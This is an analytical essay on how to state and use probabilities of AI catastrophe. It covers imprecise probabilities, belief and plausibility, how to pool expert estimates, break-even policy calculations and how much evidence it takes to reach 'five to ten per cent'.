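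Some people worry that exact figures mislead decision makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser point out in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) that researchers had rarely tested this. Alexander cites research in which the extra digits in superforecasters' estimates were informative, so events they put at 23% happened closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

A single number omits the amount of evidence behind it. Alexander gives 50% for heads on a fair coin, on a coin that may be biased in either direction, and on an unknown process whose outcomes someone has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". He doesn't consider this a fault, because a plain "no" also omits the evidence, and anyone who wants to know it can ask. He would say no if asked whether vaccines cause autism, because of dozens of excellent studies, and no if asked whether drinking monkey blood does, because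 nobody has ever suggested it.

The difference also appears when new evidence arrives. Under Laplace's rule, someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, and one more head raises that to 50.5%. For a coin nobody has tossed, the first head raises the chance from 50% to 67%. So a forecaster who states how far a particular piece of news would move their estimate also reveals something about the evidence behind it.

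### "We cannot know, so it will be fine"

According to Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2023 that people should acknowledge "radical uncertainty" about a future with AI. Cowen wrote that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press, called extinction by AI a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander called the inference from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine" the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

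His counterexample is an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, and few people would feel safe. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance doesn't help, because anyone could halve the estimated chance of death by listing a hundred more.

Cowen also argued, more convincingly, that destruction is easier to describe than a future in which many things work together. People who argue about AI for long enough may therefore become too pessimistic, just as listing an event's possible causes can lead people to overestimate its total probability. This is a reason to lower an estimate, but Cowen didn't give one.

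Alexander's rule of assigning a 50% probability under total uncertainty has the same weakness as the list of a hundred alien motives, because the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, describes an urn of marbles in unknown colours. Treating the possibilities equally gives black a 1/2 chance if they are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. Similarly, someone totally ignorant about AI would give extinction a 50% chance if the only alternative is survival, but 25% if they divide survival into three kinds. Ignorance alone therefore can't justify a low or a high estimate. Alexander adds that nobody is totally ignorant about AI, since everyone knows that most technologies don't destroy the world.

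### Belief as a set of probabilities

The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley developed an alternative, imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has exact probabilities that obey the usual rules, and the person definitely believes only what all the members agree on. Every member gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, but their probabilities for an untested coin might range from 0 to 100%. Each member updates separately on new evidence.

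The idea draws on a distinction between the balance of evidence (how far it favours one side) and its weight (how much of it there is). John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. He also denied that people can put a number on the probability of every argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*.

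An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows that many people care about weight. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. A range can fit both if red has a probability of exactly 1/3, blue has one between 0 and 2/3, and the person avoids bets with unknown odds. Defenders of single numbers reply that people may suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the urn.

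Levi also distinguished two reasons for giving a range. A person may have an exact degree of belief but not know what it is, or may have no exact degree of belief. Hinton may have given "10 to 20%" for either reason, or because his estimate varies from day to day. A published range needs a sentence explaining which reason applies.

### Making a decision with a range

A range is enough for a decision if the same option is best at every probability in it. A precaution that is worth taking only when the probability of catastrophe is above 2% is worth taking for someone whose range is 3% to 15%. Someone whose range is 0.1% to 15% needs a further rule to decide, because that range includes probabilities on both sides of 2%.

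Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several such rules with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. A player must choose one of six options:

| Option | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Average payoff if heads has a 28% chance | Average payoff if heads has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
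| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

A player who wants the best worst-case average chooses option 5, and one who wants the best possible average chooses option 2. A rule called E-admissibility keeps every option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Those are option 2 (best when the probability of heads is below 40%), option 3 (between 40% and 67%) and option 1 (above 67%). The rule rejects option 5, the cautious player's choice, because at every probability in the range some other option has a better average.

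Two other rules reject fewer options. Maximality rejects an option only if one alternative beats it at every probability in the range, so it keeps options 1, 2, 3 and 5. Interval dominance rejects an option only if its highest average is below another option's lowest, so it rejects only option 4. It keeps option 6 even though option 1 beats it at every probability in the range.

People with identical beliefs can therefore reach different decisions if they use different rules. The worst-case rule always produces an answer, but for a precaution against catastrophe, that answer depends only on the top of the range. Someone with a range of 0.1% to 15% would act exactly like someone with a single estimate of 15%. The rule is also based only on average payoffs, so it can permit a small, known chance of ruin if the average is good. For this reason, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision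 Making* (2026) uses separate settings for caution about unknown probabilities and caution about very bad outcomes.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that people who use probability ranges may turn down a certain gain. Suppose bet A loses $10 if a coin lands heads and wins $15 if it lands tails, while bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, the average payoff of each bet could be anything from −$10 to $15, so a person may refuse A and later refuse B. A person with a single probability would always find at least one bet attractive. Critics showed that some decision rules for ranges forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Other philosophers think refusing both is acceptable.

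### Ranges that evidence does not narrow

A very wide range may stay wide forever. In Vallinder's example, someone who knows nothing about a coin starts with a range from 0 to 100% and then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. The coin now looks close to fair, but the range is unchanged. The reason is that the committee includes members of unlimited stubbornness. If a member's starting opinion is worth k imaginary tosses, of which a were heads, then after n real tosses with y heads that member's probability is

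(a + y) / (k + n).

A member who starts at 90%, as confident as if they had already seen a million tosses, is still at almost 90% after the 1,000 real ones. However many real tosses follow, the committee includes someone confident enough to barely change their estimate. If every member's starting opinion counted for only ten tosses, the 1,000 real tosses would shrink a range of 10% to 90% to between 49.6% and 50.4%.

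Excluding the members that change too little in response to evidence solves the problem, but the evidence alone doesn't justify excluding them. Vallinder concludes that the choice of starting set is largely subjective, which removes much of the advantage of a range over a single number. Joyce accepts that the range doesn't change in this example, since someone who knows nothing about a coin also has no settled view on how to learn from its tosses. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that the problem doesn't arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

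Even a moderate range may not narrow soon enough to help with AI. Suppose a committee's estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, and it receives evidence that every member considers three times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. The lowest estimate rises to 0.3% and the highest to 43%, so the range is more than twice as wide in percentage points. If the evidence were 10,000 times as likely instead, every estimate would rise above 90%, but evidence that conclusive would probably arrive too late to be useful.

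Evidence can also turn an exact probability into a range, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a friend knows whether some claim is true and you have no idea, so your probability for it is anywhere from 0 to 100%. The friend paints over both sides of a fair coin, writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side, and tosses it. Before you see the result, your probability for heads is 50%. You then see that the coin landed with "true" showing, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if the claim is false. Your probability for heads is now the same as your probability for the claim, anywhere from 0 to 100%. The range would have been the same if the coin had shown "false".

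### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes measuring the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. Lohn uses a theory that the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in 1976, in which belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it from 1.

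Lohn illustrates Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. One face is known to have a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two faces are known to be blank, so the Plausibility is 1 − 2/6, or 4/6. If you have to give a single probability, you might say 1/3 because one of the three visible faces has a star, but that assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If each hidden face had an even chance of having a star, the probability would be 5/12, or about 42%.

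The same information can be written as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

Two forecasters who both say 25% could then mean very different things:

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
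|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 0.25/1 = 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.001/0.004 = 25% |

The forecaster with [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant except how chance will turn out, as when rolling a die whose faces are all visible. The other forecaster has almost no evidence either way, and their 25% is fragile, because raising C from 0.001 to 0.002 would make it 40%.

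Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, in which the worried group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the worried group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics would produce those figures with the same Belief in catastrophe. The two groups would then disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't think this happened, because the worried group also found the arguments for catastrophe more convincing. But nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it.

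Forecasters using the triplets still have to judge what counts as evidence. A forecaster who treats humanity's long survival as evidence against an AI catastrophe would have a large N and a low Plausibility. One who considers that record irrelevant to superintelligence would put most of that weight under ignorance instead, and could call extinction 99% plausible, which readers could easily mistake for a prediction.

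### Combining two experts

Suppose expert A is 15% confident of a catastrophe and expert B is 20% confident. If both regard the rest as evidence against catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Lohn multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's:

- Both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

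Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the other numbers by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The results change if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, or if an analyst gives each expert only 30% reliability and counts the other 70% as ignorance:

| The remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
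|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliability | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliability | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, 30% reliability | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If both have read the same articles, multiplying their numbers counts those articles twice. For that case, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of each pair of numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1.

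It may seem odd that experts at 15% and 20% should combine to 4.2%. With no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem for experts who both started at 50%, so each expert's low figure counts as separate evidence against catastrophe. In general,

combined odds = (A's odds × B's odds) / starting odds.

If both experts had instead started from a base rate of 1%, each would have found strong evidence for catastrophe, and the same formula would give 81%. Anyone combining independent forecasts therefore needs to know what base rate each forecaster started from, which Dempster's rule does not take into account.

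Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure it is concussion. Each gives a brain tumour 1%. The rule discards the conflict between them and makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis both allow. Lohn acknowledges that combination rules can give strange and varied results, and that experts have had less practice at estimating Belief than probability. The most useful part of the proposal, which needs no combination rule, is to ask experts who give a probability to say separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

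### The confidence behind a probability

Intelligence agencies have a similar problem and often attach "low" or "high" confidence to a probability. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) argues that these labels combine three separate questions: how much the estimate depends on evidence about the case rather than the analyst's prior assumptions, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate would change with further investigation.

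In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar was surely part of a weapons programme. But he gave this judgement with low confidence, because the agency had found no other parts of such a programme. Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and there was time to learn more.

The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why, Morell said that the mistakes over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama had asked for more information in the autumn of 2010, but by the following spring the agency had run out of ways to get it, and waiting risked letting bin Laden escape. Obama ordered the raid, although the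 evidence was weaker and opinions differed more than over al-Kibar.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals descriptions of decisions, such as a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were there. They randomly varied the answers to the three questions, and each answer affected how the professionals judged the decision. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online could tell the three apart when making their own political forecasts.

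In standard decision theory, uncertainty about a probability doesn't affect a choice that can't wait. A known 7% risk and an equal chance that the risk is 1% or 13% call for the same action, because both average 7%. They can call for different actions if there is time to learn more. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 5%, someone who knows the risk is 7% should take it now. Someone facing 1% or 13% might first investigate which is right, since there is a 50% chance that the precaution is unnecessary.

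Forecasts of AI catastrophe do poorly on all three questions. They depend heavily on prior assumptions, informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and a year of AI progress can change a forecaster's mind about when superintelligence will arrive. Because views can change this quickly, it is especially useful to date an estimate and state what would change it.

### "About 7%" in each format

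Suppose a forecaster says there is "about a 7%" chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2036. The table puts that claim in each format, with invented details. The 7% can't be derived from the range, and many triplets besides the one shown would also produce 7%. For most readers, the most useful format is a probability with answers to Friedman and Zeckhauser's three questions, because it keeps a number that others can score and compare and shows what that number is based on.

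| Format | The forecaster's statement |
|---|---|
| One number | "The probability is 7%." |
| Range | "My evidence is compatible with any probability from 1% to 20%, and I have no exact belief within that range." |
| Belief and Plausibility | "My triplet is [0.014, 0.186, 0.8]. Belief is 1.4%, Plausibility is 81.4%, and the probability is 0.014/0.2, or 7%." |
| Probability with confidence | "The probability is 7%. It depends mostly on my judgement about events without precedent. Informed people give anything from 0.1% to 40%. I see a one-in-four chance that the next year's evidence will raise my figure to 16%, and otherwise I expect it to fall to 4%." |

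## Whether policy can rest on such figures

Governments need a more accurate probability of catastrophe for some purposes than for others. Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses. Cost-benefit analysis requires the most accuracy, because an official has to multiply the loss by the probability, so a tenfold error in the probability becomes a tenfold error in the estimated benefit. Ranking risks requires only enough accuracy to put them in order. AI ranks far above asteroid impacts, for example, whether its risk is 0.5% or 10%. Coordination requires even less, because people who disagree about the probability may all accept that it is above some low figure, or adopt a placeholder so that they can get on with other work.

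Rowe and Beard warn that people easily misapply a number made for another purpose. Hinton's 10 to 20%, which he offered partly as a warning, would be easy to misuse this way. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about existential hazards and advises researchers to choose a method that suits the intended use. It rates individual opinions and opinion surveys, which produce most of the figures for AI, as low in usefulness for policy, and Delphi studies and similar exercises as medium.

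A probability estimate can fail even as a signal of someone's outlook, because people differ on which numbers count as optimistic. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

Some decisions don't need a probability estimate. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that an action which reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking however large or small the risk. An accurate estimate isn't always enough, either. Harford describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the exact probability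 of an AI catastrophe would still have to find out whether to worry more about engineered viruses or escaped AI systems.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academics or companies forecasting AI catastrophe, but they think governments should not base policy on the forecasts. They argue that a government that restricts people owes them a reason, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, because in a liberal democracy the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would definitely burden some companies and researchers in order to prevent a speculative harm.

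A forecaster could try to justify an estimate from past cases, but would find no adequate reference class for extinction by AI. The alternative is to derive the probability from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he knows the man is searching six particular busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Nobody understands the future of AI that well. Researchers have tried to estimate how much computation a human-level system needs by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison rests on shaky assumptions and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

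Without past cases or a theory, forecasters are guessing. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by AI at least a 12% chance by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it a chance at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found few quantitative models. The reasons included scenarios in which AI cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone, or looks for resources in space and leaves people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's. They add that a good record on other questions can't justify the guess, since ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimates of rare events.

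Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the guesses to be too high. They argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably fear it. In AI safety circles, they write, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. People who worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up forecasting. In a footnote, they acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates too, but they find those less persuasive and leave them out because, they say, only high estimates serve to justify restrictions. Their list is therefore a reason to distrust high figures, but it can't establish that the figures are too high on balance. Forecasters have consistently underestimated AI progress, which is evidence of an error in the other direction.

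*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends "no regret" measures, which would help whatever happens with AI. Examples are protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. The paper opposes limiting advanced AI to a few organisations, because many systems would then share the same weaknesses and fewer independent researchers could study them.

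### The replies

An employee of Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, but without numbers. They call for policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. They also predict that restricting AI would increase the danger, and the employee asked by how much.

The same reply defends forecasts as a way of tracking a risk over time. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by February 11, two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators were still predicting no invasion. The example is a good argument for forecasting wars but a weaker one for forecasting AI catastrophe, because observers could watch the Russian troops gathering and knew what an invasion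 looked like.

Several readers of the original essay objected, much as Alexander did to Cowen, that uncertainty also leaves nobody entitled to be confident that restrictions would make the danger worse. They argued that a policy meant to work across a range of estimates should work at the high end too. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, made with 90% confidence, that the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. They think the 7% upper end is a reason to give the risk more attention, though officials may take such a wide range as a sign that they can ignore it.

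Besides "no regret" measures, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models, which they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control. This advice makes sense only to someone who thinks an uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, so it depends on a probability estimate they don't state. They add that governments should be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

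Their strongest point is about legitimacy and doesn't depend on the size of the risk. A state that closes a business based on a guess wrongs its owners even if the guess turns out to be right. But developers also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. If reasonable people can reject the belief that AI has a 10% chance of killing them, they can also reject the belief that it has almost none. The principle that people should be protected from others' controversial beliefs gives no reason to protect only the developers.

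Governments have acted when estimates differed even more. Beard and colleagues mention two calculations of the risk that laboratory work on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. The US government stopped funding such experiments in October 2014 and resumed in December 2017 under a new review procedure, although scientists had not settled on a number. Withholding public money is milder than banning private research, though, and officials could easily undo it.

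### The probability at which a policy pays

An official who can't say whether the risk is 0.5% or 10% may still be able to choose a policy. Let C be the policy's cost, r the share of the risk that it removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and p the probability of catastrophe without the policy. The policy pays for itself on average if p × r × L is greater than C, so the break-even probability is

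p* = C / (r × L).

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, provides a way to measure L. US agencies value an average American life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. After allowing for ten years of ageing and discounting, Jones values a life at about 120 times a year's GDP per person. If everyone's life is worth that much relative to income, extinction would cost 120 years of GDP, without counting future generations. The costs and effects in this table are invented:

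| Policy | Cost, in years of GDP | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Choice at 0.5% | Choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and inspections, at 0.1% of GDP a year for ten years | 0.01 | 5% | 0.17% | adopt | adopt |
| Ten-year halt to advanced AI, at 20% of GDP a year | 2 | 50% | 3.3% | reject | adopt |
| The same halt, widely evaded | 2 | 15% | 11% | reject | reject |

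An official who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5% and one who puts it at 10% should both fund the research, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. They would disagree about an effective halt, but even the official at 10% should reject a halt that other countries would evade. If restrictions increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, no probability of catastrophe could justify them. Anyone arguing about a halt therefore has to consider its effects as well as the probability of catastrophe.

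The p in the formula is the probability without the policy, but published figures usually include a guess about what governments will do. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% only because they expect a halt, and would otherwise give 10%. An official who compared the 2% with the break-even of 3.3% would reject the halt that made the figure low. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer several probabilities, each for a different response by society, because a high p(doom) may mean either that people can't prevent the catastrophe or that they could but won't.

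Jones uses a fuller model to calculate how much to spend. It assumes that spending can remove at most half the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year if the risk over the next decade is 1%, 8.3% if it is 0.5%, and zero if it is 0.1%. By Jones's approximation, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.33%. Jones also ran ten million simulations in which the risk ranged from 0 to 2% and the effectiveness of spending varied widely. The average best level was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. These results support spending much more on safety if the money would reduce the risk enough, but nobody has measured how much it would.

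Deciding whether to build the technology at all requires a separate calculation, because a halt also gives up its benefits. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that transformative AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. In their baseline case, a planner acting for everyone should still develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. But Jones found in earlier work that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if AI also reduced ordinary mortality. The answer depends heavily on whether AI would cure diseases or only make people wealthier, because extra income matters less as people get richer, while extra years of life remain valuable.

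### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they give up on earth. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in the view that extinction is unfathomably bad because it would prevent all future lives. In the break-even formula, p* falls towards zero as L grows without limit, so any policy with some chance of preventing extinction would be justified, however much it sacrificed. The calculation also stops being useful, because someone could claim that halting AI has a one in a trillion chance of causing extinction, perhaps by leaving humanity without a defence against some other threat, and the halt would then have an unlimited expected loss as well.

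With finite losses, small probabilities lead to modest conclusions. Grilo's estimate of 1 in 10 million for the next ten years implies about 820 expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. At $10 million a life, removing that risk completely would be worth about $8 billion worldwide. If the loss also included 10^16 future people, the same probability would imply a billion expected deaths, and preventing them would outweigh almost everything else governments do. Pascal's wager is then a fair comparison. *Democratising Risk* criticises the study of existential risk for relying on such expected-value calculations and for tying the definition of the risk to one group's values.

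Acting on a 5% estimate does not require such enormous numbers. People routinely insure their homes against fires far less likely than that. The mathematician Gowers, who is unsure how worried to be, notes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average, counting only people alive now. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures if the 1% were well founded. They object that no sound method produced such a figure, and this objection would be just as serious if the stakes were small.

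### Which mistakes can be undone

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims. He can be right even though, in the break-even formula, a larger loss lowers the probability that justifies a precaution, because the formula is about what to do rather than what to believe. For example, a person can doubt that a building is on fire and still walk outside to check.

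Walking outside is cheap and easy to reverse. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that society may do best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. For example, suppose AI would be worth 0.2 years of GDP in each of the next ten years, or 2 in total. There is a 90% chance that its risk of causing extinction is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, which averages to 1.09%. With extinction costing 120 years of GDP:

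- Going ahead now is worth 2 − 0.0109 × 120, or about 0.7 years of GDP.
- Never going ahead is worth nothing.
- Waiting a year to learn which risk is right, and going ahead only if it is the low one, is worth 0.9 × (1.8 − 0.001 × 120), or about 1.5.

Based on the average risk, going ahead is better than a permanent ban, but a temporary halt is better than either. On this view, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to take an irreversible step, even if the best single estimate supports taking it.

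The example assumes that a year is long enough to learn the answer and that governments would then lift the halt, but neither is certain. If the year revealed nothing, waiting would only lose a year of benefits. Agencies and companies that gain power from a restriction may fight to keep it. Delay also does irreversible harm if patients die waiting for a treatment that AI would have discovered. Extinction is still the less reversible mistake, because people who wrongly delay a technology can still change their minds.

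### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Yudkowsky and Soares write that even a 5% chance of killing everyone is far more than enough to justify shutting down the entire field of AI immediately. Safety rules in other industries seem to support them. US and European aviation authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public living near a hazardous site.

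A 5% chance of extinction within ten years gives every person alive an annual risk of death of about 1 in 200, roughly 50 times the British limit of 1 in 10,000. Even a 0.5% chance would be five times the limit. By this standard, many estimates that forecasters consider reassuring would be unacceptable.

But the comparison assumes that the two kinds of figure mean the same thing. The aviation limit came from accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those were caused by failures of aircraft systems. The authorities divided that tenth among roughly a hundred possible failures, which gave a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each. Manufacturers use component tests and fault trees to show that a design meets the limit. The 5% for AI is someone's degree of belief. If an engineer had a hunch that an aircraft was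 5% likely to crash, an aviation authority would investigate, but it would want to know what might break before grounding the fleet permanently.

An aviation regulator would not certify an aircraft because its designers had a hunch that it was safe. Airlines and reactor operators need permission in advance, and a company that can't demonstrate a low risk doesn't get it. If that rule applied to superintelligence, developers would have to show that the risk is below the limit, and nobody would have to establish a specific figure such as 5%.

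Developers couldn't show from experience that the risk of an AI catastrophe is low. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. Developers would need a theory of how AI systems behave, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no adequate one exists. Without one, critics of AI can't prove that the risk is high and developers can't prove that it is low, so the policy outcome depends on which side has to prove its case.

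## Testing "five to ten per cent within ten years"

A developer who has to show that superintelligence is safe and a critic who has to show that it is dangerous both need a probability that other people can check. The problems described so far suggest seven things a forecaster should provide, whether the figure is high or low:

1. An event and a date, with a rule for what counts as AI having caused the event.
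2. A derivation that someone else can repeat, with the same inputs or with their own.
3. Agreement with the forecaster's other probabilities, such as the one for a global catastrophe over the same period.
4. The evidence that moved the estimate from its starting point, with a likelihood ratio for each piece (how many times more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't).
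5. Results from using the same method on related questions that already have answers.
6. A range, and the inputs that do most to make it wide.
7. Observations, named in advance, that would raise or lower the estimate.

Likelihood ratios are the best way to start testing "five to ten per cent", because they measure how much evidence a forecaster needs to reach that estimate.

### How much evidence it takes

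Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, in which 5% is 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. If C is a catastrophe and E is a piece of evidence, then

odds of C after seeing E = odds of C before × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so two pieces with ratios of 2 and 3 have a combined ratio of 6.

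Take 0.8% as the starting point, the interpolated LEAP estimate for 2036:

1. In odds, 0.8% is 0.008/0.992, or 0.00806.
2. In odds, 5% is 0.0526 and 10% is 0.111.
3. Dividing gives the ratios needed: 0.0526/0.00806 = 6.5 for 5%, and 0.111/0.00806 = 13.8 for 10%.

Other starting points require much more:

| Starting point | Probability | Ratio needed for 5% | Ratio needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
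| LEAP experts, global catastrophe from AI by the end of 2036 | 0.8% | 6.5 | 14 |
| LEAP experts, extinction from AI by the same date (implied) | 0.15% | 35 | 74 |
| Typical mammal species, extinction in a decade | 0.001% | 5,300 | 11,100 |

The 0.8% estimate is for the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Someone who means extinction, as Hubinger does, should start from about 0.15%, and so needs evidence five times as strong to reach five to ten per cent.

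McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, also note that learning of an event can multiply a forecaster's probability of catastrophe by at most 1 divided by the chance they had given that event. Otherwise, the chance they had given to the event and a catastrophe both happening would have exceeded their total probability of catastrophe. An expert at 0.8% could therefore jump to 5% after one event only if they had given that event a chance of 16% or less. To jump to 10%, they must have given it 8% or less.

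Moving from the mammal base rate of 1 in 100,000 to 5% requires a likelihood ratio of about 5,300, which would take more than 12 independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds. A worried forecaster could argue that a single fact is enough. *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 20,000 decades, and only the present one has AI that rivals human experts. An AI catastrophe requires such AI, and nearly every uneventful decade lacked it, so its existence could have a likelihood ratio of up to 20,000. Applied to the base rate, that gives a probability of about 17%.

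The calculation is flawed because its starting figure of 1 in 100,000 covers every way in which a mammal species dies out, while the ratio of 20,000 applies only to extinctions that resemble replacement by something more capable. If those are 1% of the total, the answer falls from 17% to 0.2%. Nobody knows the right share, so the calculation can't establish either figure. It does show that a sceptic can't just quote the base rate and wait for thousands of small pieces of evidence.

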